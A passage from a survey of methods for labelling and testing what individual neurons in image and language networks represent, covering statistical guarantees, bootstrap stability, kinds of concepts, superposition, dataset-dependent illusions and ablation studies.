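Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this is hard to avoid with generated images, because the evaluator knows that the generated images show the concept but not which control photographs do. AUC and MAD can still be used because missing labels barely change their scores, but for the same reason they cannot detect a neuron label that is too narrow. One solution is to measure recall on generated inputs and precision on existing ones, then combine the two into F1.

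For language models, *FADE* (2025) proposes four scores, because a description chosen to do well on one may do badly on others. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains how to compute them. Clarity measures whether new text written from the description activates a feature more than random text does, much as *CoSy* does with pictures. For responsiveness and purity, a language model rates how well existing passages match the description. To measure faithfulness, the researcher amplifies or removes the feature and checks whether the network's output comes to match the description. Because faithfulness depends on the feature's effect on the output, a description of the activating inputs could be accurate and still score badly on it.

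### Neuron labelling as machine learning in reverse

A label could score well on the probing images by luck, especially when a program has tried thousands of concepts. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) addresses this by comparing neuron labelling to machine learning. Labelling searches through human concepts for one that matches a neuron, much as training searches through possible networks for one that matches human labels. Both choose the candidate that does best on a sample, so the theory of how well trained networks generalise also applies to labels.

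Their guarantee needs two assumptions. The vocabulary must be finite, and the probing images must be independent random draws from the population of images that the researcher cares about. Let n be the number of images, |C| the number of concepts and δ the accepted risk of error. For coverage, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the score on the sample differs from the score in the whole population by at most

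√(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

for all concepts at once. It follows that the chosen label's true score is at most twice this amount below that of the best concept in the vocabulary. The factor of two is necessary because the sample may overrate the chosen label and underrate the best one.

With 1,198 concepts, 10,000 images and a 5 percent risk, the formula gives 0.023, so the chosen label is within 4.6 percentage points of the best one. The size of the vocabulary matters little. With the 15 billion formulas that La Rosa and Gilpin counted for up to three concepts, the distance would grow only to 7.4 points. The number of images matters more, since quadrupling it halves the error.

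But a good label and a useless one can differ by less than 4.6 points of coverage. In the example at the start of this section, "boat" and "unicorn" were 0.4 points apart. IoU distinguishes labels better, but its guarantee is weaker, because n then counts only the images that have the concept or activate the neuron. If there are 100 such images among the 10,000, the estimated IoU may be off by 0.23, which is more than most published IoUs for neurons.

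Yan and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in simulations, where the error shrank with the square root of the number of images. Coverage became accurate fastest. For a concept present in one input in 1,000, AUC and recall needed far more inputs than precision and IoU. In a sample of 10,000 images, recall for such a concept would depend on about ten of them.

The assumption about random draws also limits the guarantee to new images from the same source as the probing images. The first results of a web search are not a random sample of the images a network will process. The "buffet" margin doubled between web images and ADE20K, and using more web images would not have prevented that.

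### How stable a label is

A researcher usually has only one probing dataset, so they can't directly see how the labels would change with another. Yan and colleagues simulate new datasets by resampling the original, a technique called the bootstrap.

1. Draw 100 datasets from the probing images, each as large as the original. An image can be drawn more than once, so every new dataset repeats some images and lacks others.
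2. Run the labelling method on each dataset and count how often each label appears.
3. Starting with the most frequent label, collect labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The result is a set of candidate labels instead of a single one.

The 100 runs take less computing time than one might expect, because the network has to process each image only once. In one measurement, they added about 30 percent to CLIP-Dissect's running time.

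The next table shows how often the most frequent label appeared, averaged over neurons, in three image classifiers.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Network Dissection | 79% | **91%** | 28% |

CLIP-Dissect would often have given a different label with a slightly different sample of the same images. Network Dissection was more stable on two classifiers but much less stable on ConvNeXt-Base, where it took about seven labels on average to account for 90 percent of the runs, compared with 1.3 for ViT-B/16.

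Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the vocabulary includes the right label and that this label's true score exceeds every other by some margin. With coverage as the score, 10,000 images and 1,198 concepts, a single run finds the right label more than 99 percent of the time if the margin is five points, but the proof gives no guarantee if it is three. Nobody knows the margin for a real hidden neuron. ECII's descriptions "cross_walk" and "bushes, bush" for neuron 1 were 0.1 points apart on the probing images.

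The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all resample one dataset. If that dataset contains no beds without pillows, none of the 100 copies will contain any either. The formula in the theorem also swaps the probabilities of success and error relative to the one at the end of its proof. The candidate sets are therefore more useful as a warning about unstable labels than as a source of exact probabilities.

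The scores that researchers use to judge descriptions can be unstable too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined automatic scores for features of language models. In one method, simulation, a language model predicts a feature's activations from its description, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. When the random sample of test passages changed, this score ranked the features less consistently than chance would. In another method, detection, a model identifies which passages fit a description. Detection scores were the most stable overall and barely changed with rewording, but their rankings still changed with the sample of passages and the choice of text collection. A single score from a single sample is therefore weak evidence that one description is better than another.

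### When the right concept is missing

Every guarantee described here compares a label with the other concepts in the vocabulary. Yan and colleagues mention a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where one neuron supposedly represents cloudy areas of the lung but really responds to a particular hospital's markings. If the vocabulary contains only medical terms and that hospital treats many of the severe cases, "lung opacity" may well be the best available label.

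More X-rays from the same sources would make this label more secure by every measure in this section. The estimate of its score would become more accurate, and the bootstrap would select the label in nearly every run. The guarantee that the label is close to the best in the vocabulary would hold. But the guarantee about the candidate set would not apply, because it assumes that the vocabulary contains the right concept, and the calculation does not test that assumption.

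A low score from a large sample can be a sign that the vocabulary lacks the right concept, though a strict activation threshold can also lower the score, as it did for the perfect sky detector. A high score does not show that the vocabulary is complete, because a concept that usually appears alongside the missing concept can score almost as well. To expose the error, someone has to think of the hospital markings and find images that show either the markings or the accompanying concept alone, as with the watermarked horses.

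## The kinds of concepts that result

A neuron that responds to hospital markings and a neuron that responds to cloudy lungs could both receive the label "lung opacity". The same label can also refer to either an object in the picture or the network's answer. Some neurons respond to a texture, the background or the absence of something. Each of these cases needs its own test because each is easily mistaken for something else.

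### Objects and broader classes

The simplest concepts are familiar objects. In the SUN2012 study by Sen Sarma and colleagues, 96.2 percent of web images of dishwashers activated the neuron labelled "dishwasher", compared with 24.6 percent of other images. But an object is easily confused with its usual setting. This neuron may respond to kitchens, because photographs of dishwashers often show part of a kitchen, and kitchens were one of the ten categories the network learned to recognise. Testing the neuron on pictures of a dishwasher in a delivery van, and of kitchens without a dishwasher, would show which of the two it responds to.

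A label can also name a broader class covering several objects. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets* (2025), Ereshi Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler trained the architecture from the ADE20K experiment on several new sets of scene categories and used ECII to label the neurons. In the network with 50 categories, one neuron received the label "Jacket and Apparel". It was active for 85.0 percent of target images and 46.3 percent of the others, and the label passed the statistical test.

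If the hierarchy counts every jacket as apparel, adding "apparel" to a label that already includes "jacket" gives no new information. The label therefore doesn't show whether the neuron responds to jackets or to clothes in general. Measuring separate activation rates for pictures of hats, trousers and scarves would settle this. A single average for "apparel" could be high because most of the pictures show jackets.

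Broad classes can also fit the probing images by accident. Another neuron in the same network received the label "Fauna", with coverage of 0.936, but only 33.8 percent of the images found with that label activated the neuron, compared with 32.4 percent of other images.

### Conjunctions

Many ECII labels join two objects. In the ADE20K experiment by Dalal and colleagues, neuron 51 received the label "road, car", and 98.8 percent of the target images activated it. The neuron might activate only when both objects are present, or it might respond just to roads, which usually have cars on them.

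A single neuron can require two things at once. If it has weights of 1 for both "road" and "car" and a bias of −1, its total is above zero only when both are present. The table compares this neuron with two others that have a bias of 0.

| Neuron | Road and car | Road only | Car only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to roads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

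All three neurons are active for pictures with both objects and inactive for pictures with neither. They differ only in the two middle columns, and filling those columns requires pictures of empty roads and of cars in showrooms. The target images in the published test include few such pictures, because Dalal and colleagues searched for images that match both words. A high target rate for a conjunction is therefore no evidence that the neuron needs both parts.

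Some conjunctions seem to arise because the objects occur together. Ereshi Akkamahadevi and colleagues found a neuron labelled "Clock and Headboard" in a network with 30 scene categories. It passed both stages of the test, with a target rate of 90.0 percent in the first. Clocks and headboards have little in common except that both occur in bedrooms. A clock in a railway station would probably not activate this neuron, but nobody has reported trying it.

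The label "mountain and bushes" is harder to judge. Dalal and colleagues found it for a neuron in their original network, and Ereshi Akkamahadevi and colleagues found it again after retraining the network on the same ten categories. None of those categories is a mountain scene, but mountains and bushes line many highways. The label may recur because networks reliably learn this combination from pictures of highways, or only because the combination is common in the annotations, which both studies took from the same collection.

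### Stand-ins for output classes

The six SUN2012 neurons labelled "snowy_mountain" have the same label as one of the network's ten output categories. Their target rates were between 92.5 and 98.8 percent, and their non-target rates were between 40.8 and 68.3 percent. They may respond to snow-covered peaks, or they may be active whenever the network is about to output "snowy mountain", for whatever reason.

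The second possibility is a serious one because of where the neurons are. They belong to the last layer before the output, where the network calculates a score for each category as

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₆₄a₆₄ + b,

with a₁ to a₆₄ as the activations of the 64 neurons. The score for "snowy mountain" can rise only through these activations, so training favours neurons that are active for everything in that category. The label itself can't settle the matter. ECII received only the objects that annotators had marked, but "snowy mountain" can be both an object in a picture and the name of a category.

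Changing the categories is one way to find out. The study by Ereshi Akkamahadevi and colleagues comes close to this experiment.

| Network's categories | Neurons with a confirmed label | Labels that mention mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, no mountain scenes | 19 | 1 |
| Ten, including snowy mountains | 23 | 10 |
| Thirty, including snowy mountains and mountains | 19 | 3 |

Mountain labels became common when mountains became one of ten possible answers, and less common when the network had many more categories. We would expect this from stand-ins. But the probing images came from the same categories as the training images, so the first network was probed with few pictures of mountains that could have produced the label. A cleaner experiment would change the training categories and keep the probing images the same.

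The middle row is also problematic because snowy mountains were the only outdoor category in that set. The other nine were interiors such as offices, corridors and attics, so "mountain", "sky" and "outdoors" pick out nearly the same pictures. On new images, one of the ten neurons was active for 22 percent of the non-target images and another for 91 percent, so the ten probably do not all respond to the same thing.

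A researcher can also test whether a neuron stands in for the category without retraining the network. The test uses photographs of highways with snowy peaks behind them, which the network should classify as "highway". A neuron that responds to the peaks will be active for these photographs, but the activation of one that stands in for the category will follow the network's classification and stay low.

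### Textures, edges and backgrounds

Object annotations don't describe texture or brightness, so the results so far could not include low-level visual properties. The November 2026 study of agricultural classifiers by Dalal and colleagues instead used measurements that a program called UDAT calculated for each image patch. These 338 descriptors form 13 families. The edge family measures how sharply and in which direction brightness changes. Gabor filters respond to stripes of a given width and direction, and the Tamura family measures coarseness, contrast and directionality.

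A description logic needs classes instead of numbers, so Dalal and colleagues divided the range of each descriptor into intervals. In their example, the third Gabor descriptor has five equal intervals, and a patch with the value 0.1225 belongs to the class "0.105 to 0.150". They then gave DL-Learner's CELOE algorithm up to 60 seconds to describe each neuron with the classes of one family.

The study covered five datasets, four network architectures, three depths and five patch locations. At each depth, the researchers chose 50 neurons whose activation varied a lot and was related to the network's confidence, so the neurons are not a random sample. They ran CELOE on 70 percent of the images and tested its descriptions on the rest. A description passed if patches that fit it had significantly higher activations than patches that did not, with a Cliff's delta of 0.33 or more. Cliff's delta compares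 every fitting patch with every non-fitting patch, and is the share of pairs in which the fitting patch has the higher activation minus the share in which it has the lower one. Without ties, a delta of 0.33 means the fitting patch has the higher activation in about two thirds of the pairs.

There were 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a feature family. CELOE returned a description for 77,027 of them, and 48,013 of those were testable. The 13,164 that passed are 27.4 percent of the testable ones, as mentioned earlier, but only 12.5 percent of all combinations.

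The pass rate averaged 40.2 percent at middle depth, 26.9 percent further on and 12.0 percent in the deep layers. Part of this decline could come from the choice of tests. Dalal and colleagues chose which families to test at each depth by asking the language model Claude Sonnet which ones suited which layers. They therefore tested edge and Gabor descriptors, which had the highest pass rates (64.5 and 60.9 percent), only at middle depth. However, the pass rate for the Tamura family, which they tested at all three depths, also fell, from 55.2 to 46.6 to 33.6 percent.

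Deep layers tend to respond to objects and larger structures, but this vocabulary has no class for "leaf" or "flower", so a neuron that responds perfectly to leaves could fail every test in the study. The decline therefore does not show that deep neurons are harder to describe in general.

A researcher could test whether a neuron responds to a texture or to an object that has it by measuring the neuron's response to the texture alone, for instance as a computer-generated pattern, and then to the object with its surface smoothed. The agricultural study did not include either measurement.

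The patches were mostly background, so they are relevant to responses to the background. Networks can use such regions to classify images. Dalal and colleagues cite a model that trained on only eight background pixels per image and classified 49 percent of a plant disease dataset correctly, where guessing would give 2.6 percent. If a description passes a test on patches from the corner of a photograph, it probably concerns the background, though the same texture may also occur on the plant. Moving the plant to a new background, and showing the old background without the plant, would distinguish responses to the background from responses to the plant.

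No patch location had the highest pass rate in every dataset. The next table gives the figures for the earlier finding that pass rates did not rise with dependence on context. Its second column gives accuracy on patches alone, in percentage points above guessing.

| Dataset | Accuracy above guessing | Significant pairs | Pairs that also had a large enough difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.1% | 29.0% |
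| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 38.9% | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 53.7% | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 54.8% | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 | 47.4% | 28.0% |

The ranking of the datasets depends heavily on the criterion. Cassava comes last in the final column but second by significance alone, probably because it has the most images, which makes even small differences significant. The share does not rise with dependence on context under either criterion.

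Enlarging the patches adds another uncertainty. The networks were trained on whole photographs, but the researchers stretched each 20-pixel patch to the full input size. Stretching makes fine textures coarser, so a neuron may respond differently to the same piece of background in an enlarged patch than in the whole photograph.

### Neurons that respond to absence

Some neurons become more active when something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and something that makes the total positive when the concept is missing, such as a second concept or the bias.

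One of their examples is a unit in an ImageNet classifier that helps to recognise border collies. Features of another breed, the Leonberger, suppress it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the unit has a weight of 3 for collie features, −4 for Leonberger features and no bias.

| Picture | Features | Total before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | collie | 3 | 3 |
| B | collie and Leonberger | −1 | 0 |
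| C | neither | 0 | 0 |
| D | Leonberger | −4 | 0 |

The picture that activates the neuron most is A, which shows a collie. Leonbergers are missing from it, but so are many other things, so there is no reason to single out Leonbergers from this picture alone. A method that looks only at the most activating inputs can therefore find what excites a neuron but not what suppresses it.

Negative examples can supply the missing information, but only some do. If C and D are the negatives, "collie" already separates the examples perfectly, so adding to the concept would not improve the fit. Picture B contains a collie but does not activate the neuron, so it is evidence for "collie and not Leonberger" over "collie". Few photographs show both breeds, and a probing dataset may have none. C and D also both have an activation of zero, although D suppresses the neuron and C merely fails to excite it. Only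 the totals before ReLU show this difference. The agricultural study left out all inputs with an activation of exactly zero, so a patch that suppressed a neuron completely could not serve as a negative example.

Hesse and colleagues look for suppression in two ways. They search for the image patches that give a neuron its lowest value before ReLU. They also apply attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image raises or lowers an output, to images from other categories. To find what counts against "border collie", for instance, they would compute attribution for "border collie" on pictures of other dogs and look for regions with negative values.

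They then tested the patches by creating pictures like B. For each neuron or channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner of each. (A channel is a set of copies of one unit across the image.) The table gives the average activation afterwards in three ImageNet classifiers. The figures for ViT-B/16 are the lowest values within each image, so they are not comparable with the others.

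| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | **0.94** |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | **0.03** |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | **−0.24** |

The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect, compared with random patches, on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Suppression is therefore very common, but "absence of X" would not necessarily be a good label for all these units. The definition requires only that some concept lowers the activation, and the researchers chose the strongest suppressors from a large collection. For two of the channels in their illustrations, the eight least activating patches showed several different things, and the researchers picked three patches that went together.

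Suppression also affects the network's answers. Pasting in eight of the least activating patches changed 84 percent of correct answers, compared with 8 percent for random patches. The 84 percent figure overstates the effect of suppression, because a patch can also add evidence for another answer, as a Leonberger's face does for "Leonberger". When Hesse and colleagues prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the least activating patches changed 8.2 percent of correct answers and random patches changed 3.5 percent.

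They also showed that a network can learn to rely on the absence of a feature. They trained a classifier of skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. An existing correction, which discourages the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign", raised accuracy on images without patches from 51 to 77 percent. But when they added patches to malignant lesions, the corrected network recognised only 17 percent of them, apparently because it still used a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Discouraging this use as well raised recognition of these lesions to 43 percent. It also raised accuracy on images without patches to 81 percent, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

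A "not" in a description is weaker evidence of suppression. In Mu and Andreas's method, a formula such as "water AND NOT blue" means that a neuron's active regions rarely overlap with blue ones. When Hesse and colleagues pasted the excluded concepts into images, activations fell no further than with random patches (2.51 compared with 2.53 in VGG19). Similarly, "contains no floor" fitted the outdoor warehouses, but it would describe suppression only if adding a floor to such a picture lowered a neuron's activation.

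### Missing words and missing descriptions

A neuron can respond consistently to something that has no name. Hesse and colleagues define a concept as any family of inputs with a shared effect on a neuron, whether or not there is a word for it. For example, the Gabor interval from 0.105 to 0.150 is a property that a program can measure exactly but that nobody would mention when describing a field. The neuron for vertical rails described earlier is a milder case, because a short phrase could describe the pattern once someone had noticed it.

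When no available label fits a neuron, researchers can use examples to test whether it responds to something coherent. They show people some inputs that activate the neuron strongly and some that do not, then ask them to predict which of two new inputs will activate it more. If people succeed, the neuron responds to something coherent that the available labels do not describe. If they fail, people may be unable to see the pattern, or there may be no single pattern, as with polysemantic neurons.

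Sometimes a learner finds no adequate description. The agricultural study included 72 descriptors of shape called Zernike moments. In all 7,759 runs that returned an answer, the answer was "Thing", the class that contains everything. A result this uniform probably reflects the set-up more than the neurons. For example, this family of descriptors was the largest of the 13, and CELOE may have needed more than 60 seconds to search it. Running the search for longer or using a different learner could test this.

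Other failures come from the neuron. In the network with snowy mountains among its ten categories, ECII labelled neuron 13 "Counter and Bulletin board", with a target rate of 97.5 percent and a non-target rate of 96.9 percent. A neuron that is active for nearly every image can't be usefully labelled by whether it is active, although its stronger activations might still follow a pattern.

### How the vocabulary limits the results

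Most of these kinds of concepts can appear only if the vocabulary and the learner allow them. The table lists the main combinations from experiments in this field.

| Vocabulary and learner | What a label can be | What it cannot be |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated objects with a class hierarchy, searched by ECII | an object, a broader class, a conjunction | a texture, or an object nobody annotated |
| Image descriptors, searched by CELOE | a range of texture, edge or shape values | an object or an output class |
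| Common English words, scored by CLIP-Dissect | anything with a one-word name | a conjunction or an absence |
| Object lists, read by GPT-4 | an object, a class or a whole scene | anything the lists give no hint of |

In the ADE20K experiment, 22 of GPT-4's 27 confirmed labels name one of the network's ten output categories, sometimes with an added word such as "scene" or "interior". Only 3 of ECII's 20 confirmed labels do, and all three contain "skyscraper", which is both an annotated object and a category. Both methods labeled neurons in the same network, but ECII received no scene names, so it was unlikely to return "living room", however closely a neuron's activity tracked that category.

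For example, ECII labeled neuron 41 "open_fireplace, coffee_table", with a target rate of 88.5 percent, and GPT-4 labeled it "Living Room", with a target rate of 95.1 percent. A reader would take the first label to mean that the neuron responds to a combination of furnishings, and the second to mean that it stands in for an output category. Testing the neuron on pictures of fireplaces in restaurants, and of living rooms without a fireplace or a coffee table, could show which label fits better.

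How a researcher organises the vocabulary can also rule out some descriptions. In the agricultural study, each run used a single family of descriptors, so no description could combine a sharp edge with a coarse texture, even though measurements of both were available.

Some disagreements between labels have causes other than the vocabulary. ECII labelled neuron 39 "side_rail", which had a target rate of 35.8 percent, while GPT-4's label "Bicycle" reached 82.7 percent. Annotators would presumably have listed an object as ordinary as a bicycle, so ECII probably could have returned it but ranked another class higher. A researcher can find the cause by checking whether "bicycle" is in the hierarchy and, if so, scoring it on ECII's own examples. If it is not in the hierarchy, the vocabulary is the cause. If it is there but has lower coverage than "side_rail", the cause is the examples or the scoring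 rule. If it has higher coverage, the search missed it.

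## Why one neuron may not stand for one concept

Checking whether "bicycle" is in the hierarchy can explain why two methods labelled neuron 39 differently, but it assumes that the neuron has one right label. The neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or the network may represent bicycles with a pattern of activity across many neurons. A label can also fit the neuron on one dataset but not on another, or describe a neuron that the network doesn't need. Researchers have raised all of these objections to treating single neurons as concepts, and the latest replies date from November 2026.

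### Patterns across many neurons

In a distributed representation, the combined activations of many neurons encode a concept. The simplest such combination is a direction, a weighted sum of a layer's activations. For two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂, 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ is a direction. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for the others. A direction yields one number per input, just as a neuron does, so a concept learner can describe it in the same way.

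Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions in a layer's activation space. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they found the test images that most activated a neuron and those with the highest value along a random direction. Both sets of images looked coherent. For example, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In the image classifier AlexNet, the top photographs for neurons and for random directions also looked coherent. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the layer as a whole carries the meaning, and that single neurons are no better than random directions for studying it.

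However, they judged the lists by eye, and Network Dissection's rotation test, the earlier comparison of single neurons with random mixtures, gave the opposite result. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) then checked whether the network could still use the mixed layer. They kept the lower layers fixed and retrained the upper ones, which raised accuracy from 50.3 to 51.9 percent with the original neurons and to 51.7 percent with the mixtures. The mixtures were almost as useful to the network as the original neurons, even though far fewer of them matched a concept.

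The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues found a mixture whose top images consistently showed heads, but across the whole dataset it overlapped with heads less than the best single neuron did. A short list of top images can't show this, because it leaves out the heads that the mixture misses.

The rotation test shows that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, but another direction might match a given concept even better. In the scene classifier, for example, a weighted sum of all 64 neurons recognised paper towels although the neuron with that label did not. How well neurons match concepts also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations during training, the number of matched concepts fell significantly while accuracy stayed about the same (50.5 percent,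 compared with 50.0).

### Storing three features in two neurons

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to things with no obvious connection. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a neuron in an image classifier for which a program repeatedly generated the same picture, a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. The most influential explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has neurons. The features can't each have their own neuron, so *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) concludes that neurons must be polysemantic.

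A layer with two neurons can represent three features. In an invented example, neuron A is active for beds and cars, and neuron B is active for boats and cars. The next layer has one neuron for each object, which computes A − B for beds, B − A for boats and A + B − 1 for cars. The table gives the activations of these three neurons after ReLU.

| Image shows | A | B | Bed neuron | Boat neuron | Car neuron |
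|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bed | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| a boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| a car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| a bed and a boat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

As long as each image shows one object, the next layer identifies it without error. An image with both a bed and a boat produces the same activations as a car, so the network misses both objects and detects a car that isn't there. This is called interference. If each object appears independently in 1 percent of images, a bed and a boat appear together in only one image in 10,000, compared with one in four if each appears in half the images. Superposition is therefore useful mainly when features are rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports this pattern in small networks trained on artificial data, which could represent more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse.

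A concept learner that has to describe neuron A is given beds and cars as positives and boats as negatives. No single object separates the two sets, but "bed or car" does so perfectly. This description is correct, but a reader who looks for something beds and cars have in common will not find it. The network also treats the two differently, since the next layer uses B to tell them apart. If cars are rare among the positives, the learner may leave them out of the description. With 90 beds, 10 cars and 100 boats, "bed" alone has a coverage of 95 percent, and a learner that prefers short descriptions may stop there.

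A neuron may appear to respond to unrelated things only because the vocabulary lacks the property they share, like the vertical rails that Mu and Andreas found, so a list of unrelated things does not prove superposition. Weak labels do not prove it either. The high non-target rates in the scene classifier could mean that its neurons have second meanings or that the labels are too narrow.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that superposition ever explained the best-known polysemantic neurons. These came from the image classifier InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames problems in the network's architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same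 model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is strong evidence that the number of polysemantic neurons does not depend only on how many features the network has to fit. However, the evidence comes from one family of image classifiers, and Cammarata presents the broader argument as a working hypothesis.

A neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs can still have a single effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". A learner that saw only the inputs would return something like "password tools or the Bible" and miss this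 shared effect.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Neuron A in the example would count, because it always raises the totals of both the bed neuron and the car neuron. If their figure holds beyond their sample, this simple form of superposition is rare in the model's neurons. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. The figure also depends on which concepts their method can recognise in a neuron's output.

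### One neuron in different datasets

Researchers often interpret a neuron from the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can mislead. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most.

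The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each list on its own would have suggested a clear label that the other two contradicted.

The annotators did not know which lists contained top sentences and which contained random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the lists for neurons, but in only 14 percent of the lists of random sentences. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Lists for random directions had patterns about as often as lists for neurons, at 82 percent.

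Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region, so the top sentences of a collection tend to be neighbours. Likewise, the ten northernmost towns in Italy have much in common, as do the ten northernmost towns in India, but the two groups have little in common with each other except their position.

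Some patterns did hold across collections. In 27.0 percent of neuron-word pairs in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. The same was true of 22.7 percent of pairs in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4 percent showed a trend in both.

Negative examples from the same collection would not have exposed the problem. Among Quora questions, the label "asks what a song means" could separate the strongest activations from the weakest perfectly. A researcher has to test the label on text from a different source, just as Dalal and colleagues tested labels from ADE20K on web images.

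*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why the illusion may not affect all neurons. The paper studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. It also draws its text from a very diverse collection, so each set of top prompts comes from at least two sources. But it concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations occurred in only one kind of text. Another reason for caution about the BERT result is that the 768 numbers are not the outputs of an activation function, so the main argument for treating neurons as special, explained below, does not apply to them.

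The choice of dataset still matters for newer work. Commenting on the November 2026 results, testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Labels that hold only for familiar text help little with that.

### What happens when researchers remove neurons

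Researchers usually test whether a network uses a neuron by ablating it, which means fixing its activation at zero or at its average value and measuring what changes.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one category matter more than others. They measured this preference with a selectivity index,

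selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the average activation for the neuron's favourite category and r is the average for all the others. A neuron with averages of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. They then set one neuron or activation map at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on new images rose. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.095). In a classifier of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Selective units are the easiest to label, and these results suggested that they might be a distraction.

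Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual categories. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a classifier with 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percent for youth hostels and by 15 percent for bedrooms. If these are percentage points, the loss for youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by just 23/365, or 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" category by 50 percent.

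More than half the units in that layer caused a drop of over 10 percent in at least one category. Chance alone would produce a drop in at least one of 365 categories, but it can't explain drops this large, because the gains in other categories were slight. Selective units also tended to cause larger drops in their worst-affected category. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a selective neuron may have almost no effect on a network's average performance and still matter a great deal for a few categories.

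Networks may not need class-selective neurons. Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but another network could learn the same task differently. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalising class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they found that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that it can sometimes impair them.

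A small effect from one ablation can also mislead if several neurons carry the same information. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 when a bed is present, and the next layer detects a bed if their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing any one neuron leaves a sum of 2, so the output stays the same, although the network depends on the three together. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a case like this in a language model. Ablating a readable unit that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words changed the next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing the feature's direction from all units at once.

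Concepts differ in the same way in image generators. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that switching off 23 neurons removed Van Gogh's style from a generator's pictures, but the generator could still draw dogs after all 14 neurons identified for "dog" were switched off.

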